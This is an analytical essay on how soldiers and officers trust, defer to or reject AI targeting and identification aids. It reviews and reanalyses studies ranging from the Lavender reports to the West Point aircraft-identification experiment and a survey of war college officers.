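The fear of rubber-stamping owes much to reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they matched. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender's list of potential targets included as many as 37,000 people at one point. Unnamed intelligence officers said they spent only seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes a reply from the Israel Defense Forces, which said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

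If the 90% figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, and checking each person's sex would have caught only the women among them. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken more than 6,000 hours. The officers said they checked so briefly because the list was long and most people on it were of low importance, so their haste need not reflect great faith in the software. Where commanders accept a check of a few seconds, even an officer who distrusts the system may approve most of its names.

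*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* points to Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to take precautions to verify that their targets are military objectives. Formal approval alone does not meet this requirement. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the common view that decision aids merely support human judgement. They argue that as these aids take on identifying, selecting and nominating targets, the aids could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their concerns include cognitive bias, system error and speed, any of which could lead an officer to approve a strike without verifying the target.

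There are also psychological reasons to expect deference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that accepting a machine's answer saves mental effort, and that it may also make guilt easier to bear, because the person can share the blame with the machine or with whoever authorised its use.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

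Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars have repeated this expectation so often, frequently without empirical evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, as they clearly are in decisions about strikes.

He tested the expectation with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting aid and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler call the method an experimental survey, in which participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts on simulated targets.

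Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). More detailed information reduced the difference. Shereshevsky writes that it "eliminated the gap", but the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, says only that explanations reduce algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

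An officer could respond to collateral damage in this way without disliking machines. The officer might think that a human analyst's identification is 90% likely to be right and the software's 80%. For a strike that endangers nobody else, the officer might require 70% certainty and approve both targets. For a strike that would also kill a family, the officer might require 85% and approve only the analyst's target. A modest doubt about the software would then affect the decision only when civilians are at risk.

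A reader commenting on Schneier's post about the paper reports that participants in the second experiment saw explanatory data, with three points of source data in each scenario. If only the second experiment included these data, the comparison of brief and detailed advice is between two experiments, and other differences between them could explain part of the change. The commenter also lists male gender, conservative politics and vengefulness towards the adversary as factors that raised approval, so an officer's approval may reflect the officer's traits as well as the evidence.

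### Fewer approvals or better ones

The abstract, the project description and Shereshevsky's essay do not mention any target that the researchers knew to be wrong. They describe how willing people were to approve a strike, which cannot show whether those people would catch a mistake. In the following invented example, 20 of every 100 recommended targets are wrong.

| Source of the advice | Right targets approved (of 80) | Wrong targets approved (of 20) | All strikes approved |
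|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Software, with careful officers | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| Software, with reluctant officers | 60 | 15 | 75 |

Both groups with software approve 15 fewer strikes than the group with human analysts, so counting only approvals would not distinguish the two. The careful officers catch 17 of the 20 errors. The reluctant officers refuse a quarter of all targets, whether right or wrong, and let 15 errors through. In signal detection theory, the careful officers' refusals reflect a better ability to tell right targets from wrong ones, while the reluctant officers are only less ready to fire.

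The reluctant officers also show that aversion and automation bias can coexist. They reject good advice from software more often than the first group rejects it from people, yet they still approve three-quarters of the software's wrong targets. Even if a comparison shows that people do not favour the machine over a human analyst, they may still trust both too much. If the software is less accurate than the analysts, approving fewer of its targets may be good calibration rather than aversion.

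The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. They could increase approval of right targets, wrong targets or both. In earlier work, explanations reduced reliance on bad plans in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but increased reliance on unreliable aids in the Fort Sill study. Planting errors among the targets, as the West Point experiment did with its advice, would show which approvals a targeting aid's explanations increase.

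### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 civilians advice that was often wrong during a simulated drone task meant to make them unsure of themselves. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol. A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that errors could kill children.

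The robot had been introduced as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed with them at random in half the trials. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% in those trials. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time.

The two rates from the standard trial can be estimated from these figures. If first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as when it agreed, participants gave up about 53% of their right answers (over-reliance) and kept about 28% of their wrong ones (under-reliance). Although the robot's opinions were random, participants switched somewhat more often when they were wrong than when they were right, but not by enough to make up for the right answers they abandoned.

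Whether this was automation bias depends on what participants could have known. They received no feedback, and their only evidence besides the robot's advice was their memory of a symbol. Someone who felt unsure and assumed that the robot was usually right had good reason to switch. Participants could also learn little about the robot's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. An aid with 90% accuracy would have agreed with them in about eight of the 12 trials, and the random robot agreed in about six. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people trust an untested machine than of a failure to check one.

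Participants' confidence supports this interpretation. Those who kept their answer after a disagreement had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, and those who reversed it had started at 49. The second group's confidence was 48 after switching, so they deferred without becoming more confident. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also reversed more often. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of their answers after a disagreement, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

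Like the Israeli personnel, these participants were more cautious about killing. Those who first identified a target as civilian were less likely to reverse their answer than those who first identified it as an enemy. But Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. The participants had only a fading memory to rely on, while an officer who can consult a video feed or a second source has much more information.

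### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy. The experiment followed a 2023 pilot study that recommended more controlled experiments. Each cadet played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon and protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, which lasted about 20 seconds, someone appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). The cadets could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

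A third of all the clips had correct labels of the kind that computer-vision software produces, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. The first 54 cadets watched clear video. When the labels made no difference to their decisions, the researchers suspected the clips were too easy and showed darker, blurred versions to another 27 cadets.

| Label | Right decisions with clear video | Right decisions with blurred video |
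|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these percentages as results for one of its two series of clips, but their averages match its totals for both series. In the statistical models, the labels had no significant effect in either round.

The evidence for no effect is weak in the blurred round, which had only 27 participants. For a person in military clothing with a rifle, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even this 17-point difference was not significant. A larger share of cadets reported that the labels influenced them when the video was blurred. With clear video, 29% said that correct labels had a positive effect on their decisions and 34% said that wrong labels had a negative effect. With blurred video, these figures rose to 38% and 45%.

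Dobos and colleagues, who report the same experiments, suggest that cadets ignored the labels partly because the briefing had warned that some might be wrong. People also tend to trust what they can see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar source. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake, which was reasonable given that the labels were wrong half the time. The experiments on the first-failure effect suggest that cadets might have scrutinized the labels much less if they had been right in the previous thousand clips.

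The cadets were sometimes wrong to trust their own eyes. One of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera. When it was wrongly labeled and the person wore military clothing, cadets correctly held their fire in an estimated 32% of cases with clear video and 20% with blurred video. Correct labels could have helped them avoid this mistake, but had no significant benefit in the models. Most cadets remained confident even when they decided wrongly. Rejecting a machine's information can be as deadly as accepting it. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after disregarding correct data.

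Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that, with clear video, the cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held their fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. Both figures fit the models if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9% the share of decisions to shoot that were right. In that case, nearly a third of the cadets' shots were at people without weapons, and their problem was shooting too readily.

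### Why the results differ

The robot and the Australian labels were each right half the time, but participants followed the robot in most disagreements, while the cadets ignored the labels. This is probably because the cadets had better evidence to check the advice against. They could compare a label with a person on the screen for up to 20 seconds, and could often see when the label was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not look at the symbol again, so the robot's wrong advice looked the same to them as its right advice.

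The studies also defined following a machine differently. The Israeli experiments compared approval of a machine's advice with approval of a human's. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser, so their participants might have followed a person's advice just as often. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) makes that seem possible. In that experiment, 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose, alone, how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. Afterwards, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

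After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again, 16 of them back to their original choice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes were not errors.

| Participants | Evidence besides the advice | What the researchers measured | Result |
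|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli personnel | Information about the target, with more detail in some cases | Approval of strikes, by source | Lower approval with software |
| Civilians with a robot | Brief memory of a symbol | Reversals after a disagreement | 58% |
| Australian cadets | Video of the person | Right decisions, by type of label | No significant effect |
| American cadets | Description of the dilemma | Answers changed after advice | 49% with a robot, 48% with a human |

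The robot's advice still influenced participants who had already given their own answer. Asking the same question again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all the American cadets who changed their answer once changed it again when the advice reversed, which is consistent with some of them responding to the latest prompt. A control group that answered twice without advice would show how many people change their minds anyway. The number of reversals also cannot be applied directly to officers who see the recommendation from the start.

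Differences in stakes explain less than they appear to, because all these experiments involved imaginary deaths and the reminder about children did not stop civilians from deferring to the robot. Military experience may matter more, but the Israeli personnel and the civilians also did different tasks and received different advice. Giving both groups the same targets and the same advice, including its errors, would separate the effect of experience from that of the task.

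In the reports from Gaza, officers said they had a long list of people whom they considered unimportant. A survey respondent who considers a few simulated strikes and knows that researchers are studying the answers has more reason to deliberate. The Israeli experiments count against the claim that military personnel naturally defer to targeting software, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that officers would approve its targets quickly if their commanders expected them to clear hundreds a day.

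### Careful approval of many more targets

Shereshevsky sees a greater danger in the number of targets than in automation bias. In his example, human analysts identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Even if officers approved 90% of the analysts' targets and only half of the software's, the number of approved strikes would rise from 90 to 9,125, and all of them could be lawful.

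Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this would erode restraint, because the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces have left many lawful targets alone partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. One remedy they discuss is to presume that a strike recommended by software is illegal when the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. Another is to allow civilian harm from such strikes only when the target has high value. Both would restrain even an army whose officers checked every recommendation, although Shereshevsky acknowledges that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

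Software can also influence which targets people consider before they approve one. In the experiments above, the researchers chose the cases that participants judged. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building on a crowded screen. The commander may examine that building carefully but never consider the ones the software did not highlight.

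## Knowledge of AI and the tendency to follow wrong advice

Knowledge of AI and skill at the task might each protect an officer from wrong advice. An officer who has only knowledge of AI, for example that software trained on pictures taken in clear weather may do badly in haze, knows that the advice may be wrong but not when. Skill at the task, such as telling two aircraft apart by their tails, often lets an officer see that the advice is wrong without knowing anything about the software. Two linked experiments were designed to measure the effect of knowledge of AI, but their participants also differed greatly in skill at the task.

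### A curve of reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand a subject. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it and reject even good advice. People who know a little rely on it too much, because they think they understand it but have not learned its limits. People who know a lot can judge when to check it, so they rely on it about the right amount.

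Horowitz and Kahn tested this with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, and published the final version in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more, from pictures that obscured some of the features. The last five of the ten were harder.

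After most first answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions said that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these circumstances or was still going through it. The researchers call these high and low confidence, but the descriptions cover only the adviser's preparation and give no probability. Combining the two advisers, the two descriptions and right or wrong advice produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer. The conditions came up at random, so advisers described as extensively tested were wrong about half the time, as often as those still in testing.

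The researchers measured each participant's AI background with an index that combined three scores. The familiarity score reflected whether participants had heard, read or studied something about AI. The experience score reflected whether they had programmed, or had used applications such as translation software and recognised that these applications use AI. The knowledge score came from two quiz questions. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often participants changed their answers after AI advice.

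| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who changes 25% of their answers may be correcting mistakes, and someone who changes 20% may be keeping answers that were right. The curve therefore shows how readily people take advice, but not whether those at the left end were averse to good advice or those at the peak accepted too much bad advice.

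Among participants who got fewer than three of the five practice aircraft right, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This is better evidence that knowledge improves judgement, but the rise could have another cause, because the share also increases when people's first answers get worse. Someone whose first answers are wrong 70% of the time would reach 70% by accepting contrary advice at random.

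The right-hand end of the curve is the least certain. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% for the combined index appears to be the model's estimate for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, the published coefficients give roughly 19%. The people who knew most about AI therefore changed their answers about as often as those who knew least. One group may have been well calibrated and the other averse, but the rate of changing answers cannot distinguish calibration from aversion.

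The index also leaves out the knowledge an officer would need most, which is what makes image-recognition software fail. Neither of the two quiz questions covered this, though one covered, among other things, whether machine learning is a type of AI.

### The experiment at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, carried out in 2022, who were also about 25 or younger and had attended university. They saw reasons to expect either group to make more errors. Cadets might make more because officers who must decide quickly and lack technical training might defer to a machine. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat, so they might instead make fewer.

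| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, model estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

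The cadets made far fewer commission errors. They also paid attention to the adviser's description, which the matched public sample almost ignored. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their confidence to a system's accuracy. Following the description was sensible given what the cadets knew, but it did not help them find the right answers because the description gave no information about the adviser's real accuracy in this experiment. A supplier could gain the same extra deference by exaggerating its testing.

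Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered much less. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after a human analyst's, while the public changed 12.1% and 11.1%. The two groups may therefore differ more in how they respond to advice in general than in how they respond to automation.

The paper also reports inconsistent rates of changing answers. In the text, the overall rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but in the summary tables they are 14% and 23%, about twice as high. The paper does not explain the difference. If it affects the results for both descriptions of the adviser equally, cadets still changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the reported rates of 8.5% and 4.6% may be too low.

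### Which trials the 3.9% includes

The two estimates of how often cadets followed wrong advice, 3.9% and 8.3%, seem to describe the same errors. Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, because a picture in the harder rounds could hide a feature completely and leave participants unable to check the advice. An AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so the 236 cadets would have completed about 524 such trials (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 in the paper. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560 trials, close to the paper's 1,592.

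The totals therefore appear to include every easier round with AI advice, even the half or so in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Removing those rounds leaves about 258 cadet trials and 796 public trials. The error rates are then 7.8% for cadets (20 errors) and 18.0% for the public (143 errors), which almost match the model's estimates.

Even these rates understate over-reliance, because they aren't limited to opportunity trials and so include cases where the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of first answers in these rounds, but accuracy during practice is a rough guide.

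| Assumed accuracy of first answers | Right answers that wrong advice contradicted | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets, 77% as in practice | 199 | 20 (10%) |
| Cadets, 52% like the public | 134 | 20 (15%) |
| Public, 52% as in practice | 414 | 143 (35%) |

Cadets were probably less accurate with a time limit and obscured pictures than they had been in practice, so the first row may be too favourable to them. But they do better than the public under either assumption. The difference between the groups is larger if we count only the trials in which the advice could have misled someone.

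### An aversion rate that includes agreement

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public showed algorithm aversion at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice, but the way they counted aversion does not support this conclusion.

The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are about what one would expect if the trials in which it agreed were also included. The paper also defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who answers "enemy" and keeps that answer after the AI agrees therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

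Suppose an officer always identifies aircraft correctly. The AI agrees with the officer in half of the trials and gives wrong advice in the other half, which the officer rejects. This scoring would give the officer an automation-bias rate of 0% and an aversion rate of 50%, although the officer has never turned down good advice.

The cadets' results also suggest that the 229 cases of "aversion" were not all real rejections of the AI's advice. These cases make up about 89% of the roughly 258 trials in which the AI was right. If each had been a real rejection, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of those trials. Guessing would have produced about 50% wrong answers, and cadets had made mistakes in only 23% of the practice rounds.

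The less likely explanation for a total of about 524 is that it includes every trial in which the AI contradicted the first answer, across all ten rounds. That would conflict with the statement that only easier rounds counted. It would also mean that the cadets' first answers were right only about half the time, no more often than the public's, even though the cadets had scored much better in practice.

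So 44% is not the share of good advice that cadets rejected, and the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias comes mostly from the scoring. Cadets may have been much better than the public at accepting good advice, or hardly better, depending on how accurate their first answers were. Subtracting 229 from 258 leaves about 29 trials in which cadets changed a wrong answer to match right advice. If their first answers were 77% accurate, they had 59 mistakes to correct and kept about half of them. If their accuracy was only 52%, they had 124 mistakes and kept 77% of them. By the same reasoning, the public kept about 80% of its mistakes.

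These last estimates are rough, because a random draw rarely divides trials exactly in half. They also imply that the public changed to wrong answers nearly twice as often as to right ones (143 times against 78), which is odd because people who are mostly guessing should follow right and wrong advice about equally often. The counts for each combination of first answer and advice would show whether this happened. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, they would not show whether people kept an answer because they were confident in it or because they distrusted the system.

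### Whether education explains the cadets' result

The experiment included no teaching and did not compare cadets before and after a course, but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that teaching works. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that the study suggests such training could be effective and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

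The two groups differed in many ways besides their education in AI. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey in return for a small amount of course credit. These volunteers may have been more interested or more careful than the cadets who did not take part.

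The three years between the surveys are a larger problem, because ChatGPT came out after the first one. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Yet they partly attribute the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. More cadets also disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people (by 6.9 percentage points), while the public agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. Three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have produced that scepticism even if West Point had no effect. Testing civilian American students in 2025 would have removed the differences in both time and country.

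The paper's regression adjusts for some of the other differences between cadets and the public, namely AI background, attitudes to AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. After this adjustment, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still 61% lower than the public's (95% confidence interval 19% to 81%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and the estimated association was slightly towards more errors among people with more background. In the raw counts, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 62% lower, and accounting for AI background did not shrink this gap much. If knowledge of AI, as the index measures it, explained the cadets' advantage, the adjustment should have removed a good part of it.

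This doesn't rule out the proposed curve. The regression fitted a straight line to AI background, and a straight line fitted to a curve that rises and falls can be nearly flat. But the curve doesn't clearly predict good calibration for the cadets either. Kahn and colleagues place them further along it, towards good calibration, but in the model by Horowitz and Kahn, people change their answers most at an index of about 0.42, and the average cadet scored 0.41. The unadjusted averages peak nearer 0.2, which would put the cadets past that peak. The two papers also weight the index differently, so a cadet's place on the curve is a guess.

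Motivation is another possible explanation. People who expect to command soldiers may take an aircraft-identification exercise more seriously than members of a survey panel. Carelessness would explain both the public's poor practice scores and its indifference to whether the adviser had finished testing. A cadet who studied the picture for the full ten seconds would be harder to mislead, regardless of what the academy had taught about AI.

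### Skill at the task itself

The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and the full sample of 9,000 did about as badly, with 53%. The reliance curve therefore describes how people respond to advice on a task most of them could hardly do.

This affects whether taking the advice was a mistake. Contrary advice is worth accepting only from an adviser more accurate than oneself, so a cadet who is right 77% of the time needs a much better adviser than someone who is guessing. The advisers in this experiment were right only half the time, but nobody had told the participants. The public's apparent automation bias may have been a reasonable response from people who knew they were bad at identifying aircraft.

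Horowitz and Kahn found that less skilled participants changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got none of the five practice aircraft right did so in over 25% of cases, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. That difference is about as large as the one between the lowest point and the peak on the combined index of AI background. Participants had received feedback in practice, so they had some idea of how good they were. The exception was advice from a well-tested human analyst, after which participants changed their answers about 24% of the time however well they had done in practice.

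In the West Point regression, practice accuracy did not significantly predict following wrong advice. This is only weak evidence that skill doesn't help people resist such advice. Skilled participants have more right answers to give up, so the way Kahn and colleagues counted errors hides some of these participants' resistance. Five practice rounds are also too few to measure skill well. A person with a true accuracy of 77% would get three or fewer right about a third of the time.

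Experimenters can reduce this problem by training people before introducing the aid. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a study of genetic influence on automation bias, used a C2 task in which participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. Everyone had 20 practice trials, and anyone who scored below 70% had 20 more. All participants then completed 50 trials without the aid and 50 with an aid that was always right, followed by 200 in which it was right 80% of the time. The researchers could compare each person's use of the aid with what that person could do alone.

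Without such a comparison, it is hard to say whether people relied on an aid too much. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a task with uncrewed vehicles in which novices had only 20 manual training trials and were never tested without the automation. The paper lists this as a limitation and cites evidence that people rely more on automation the more their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability. But people can misjudge their own ability. A new officer who underrates their skill at identifying aircraft will follow wrong advice too often, and feedback on their unaided work might help more than a lesson on neural networks.

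### Experts and novices

Few experiments seem to have compared experts and novices directly on the same C2 task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, another experiment with novices and uncrewed vehicles, mentions studies of experts in soldier manoeuvring, nuclear power plant control and nautical navigation. Those studies generally found that people performed better when automation showed its reasoning. But the experts were often supervising a system and stepping in when necessary, while novices in laboratories usually judge one recommendation at a time. Differences between expert and novice results could therefore come from the tasks as easily as from expertise.

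Airport security offers a closer comparison. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners and novices searched X-ray images with and without an automated aid. Novices detected more with the aid but still less than the experts, whose detection rates were high with or without it. The experts went along with the aid more often than the novices did, but they could have done so without deferring to it. Someone who is usually right will often agree with an aid that is usually right, just as the cadets often agreed with correct advice. The experts' ratings of trust were also unrelated to how often they went along with the aid.

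In other fields, experience has protected people from some errors but not others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research on mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. It warns against generalising from this result, because experienced pilots in the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

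Both findings make sense if skill and long use of automation have separate effects. A skilled person who looks at a wrong recommendation is more likely to see the error. But people who work for years with a system that seldom fails learn that they can safely pay attention to other things. An air-defence officer with ten years' service might spot a mislabelled airliner at once and still be slower than a newcomer to notice that the system has missed an aircraft. The West Point experiment could not have detected this, because it measured only commission errors.

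People can also abandon what they know to follow wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, people with access to the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Rewards for accuracy made people seek the advice less and answer more accurately, but they were still far less willing to withhold an answer than people who had no AI.

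In air defence, an officer can report an aircraft as unknown and wait for more data, which is often the right choice. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to choose friend or enemy, so the cadets' low error rate does not show whether confident advice would make them choose when they should have waited.

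## Rank, responsibility and stated trust

The West Point cadets were at the start of their careers, while an officer who approves a strike or a plan in a headquarters may have served for twenty years. Seniority could make that officer rely on software more or less than a cadet would.

A colonel has seen more operations than a lieutenant and may recognise a bad recommendation sooner, but is further from the data. The lieutenant at the console can compare the aid's label with the radar track, while the colonel may get only a short report that the track is hostile, with no sign that the judgement came from software. Suppose an aid mislabels 100 aircraft and the lieutenant catches 50 of the errors. If the colonel also had the raw data and caught half of the remaining errors, 25 would get through, compared with 45 if the colonel saw only the reports and caught a tenth of them.

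Rank also affects who can overrule the aid and who takes the blame. A colonel can reject a recommendation on personal judgement, while a lieutenant may first have to convince a superior. Suppose an officer disagrees with an aid and thinks the aid has a probability *p* of being right. Following it will be a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and overruling it will be a mistake with probability *p*. If a mistaken override brings *k* times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, an officer who wants to minimise blame will follow the aid whenever

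*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 3, the officer follows any advice that has more than a 25% chance of being right, including advice that is probably wrong. In a unit that blames people more for trusting the machine than for overriding it, *k* is below 1 and the officer rejects some advice that is probably right. A questionnaire about trust in the aid would not predict either choice. Junior and senior officers may well face different values of *k*, but which group risks more by overriding the aid probably varies between units.

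Subordinates may also copy a superior's attitude to the software. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research on trust "by proxy", in which people trust an AI because of how they have seen others use it. He expects such social effects to be strong in armed forces, where leaders set the norms.

### Senior officers rate imaginary systems

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The American services draw their future generals and admirals from these students, most of whom were between 36 and 55 years old. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings.

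He used a conjoint design, which measures how much each feature of something contributes to people's overall opinion of it. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied in nine attributes:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose
- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
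- the number of soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation that applied
- which other country had adopted the technology

A computer randomly chose the level of each attribute. After each description, the officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

Because the attributes were combined at random, descriptions with maximum precision had, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and regulations as those with moderate precision, so if they received higher ratings, precision was the reason. The table shows average trust for several attribute levels. The figure for strikes is calculated by subtracting Lushenko's reported differences from the averages for the other uses.

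| Attribute | Level | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 |
| | Substantial | 0.62 |
| | Maximum | 0.70 |
| Purpose | Strikes | about 0.61 |
| | Protection | 0.66 |
| | Intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| Autonomy | Full | 0.59 |
| | Shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Regulation | American | 0.66 |
| | International | 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level | 0.47 |

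Nearly all these averages are above the neutral point, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical. The officers barely distinguished moderate from substantial precision, and going from moderate to maximum raised their trust by less than half a point on the original five-point scale. On the rescaled measure, trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of civilian deaths than at the lowest, a difference nearly three times as large as the one for precision. The platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference.

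The officers knew from the description how many civilians had died. An officer deciding whether to approve a strike has only an estimate, which may come from the same software as the recommendation. The description also gave the aid's precision as a fact, whereas someone using a real aid has to judge its precision from the supplier's claims and the errors that are discovered.

Some officers explained their ratings. One wanted precision "above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Evidence about an aid's accuracy could change the first officer's trust. The second officer's refusal would be poor calibration if an aid became almost perfect.

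The officers in this survey received no advice that they could follow or reject. Lushenko argues that their ratings contradict scholars who claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The ratings would contradict that claim only if stated trust predicted behaviour, which it did not among the Army aviators who chose when to use automation. An officer could rate precise systems above imprecise ones in every description and still approve a wrong target without checking it.

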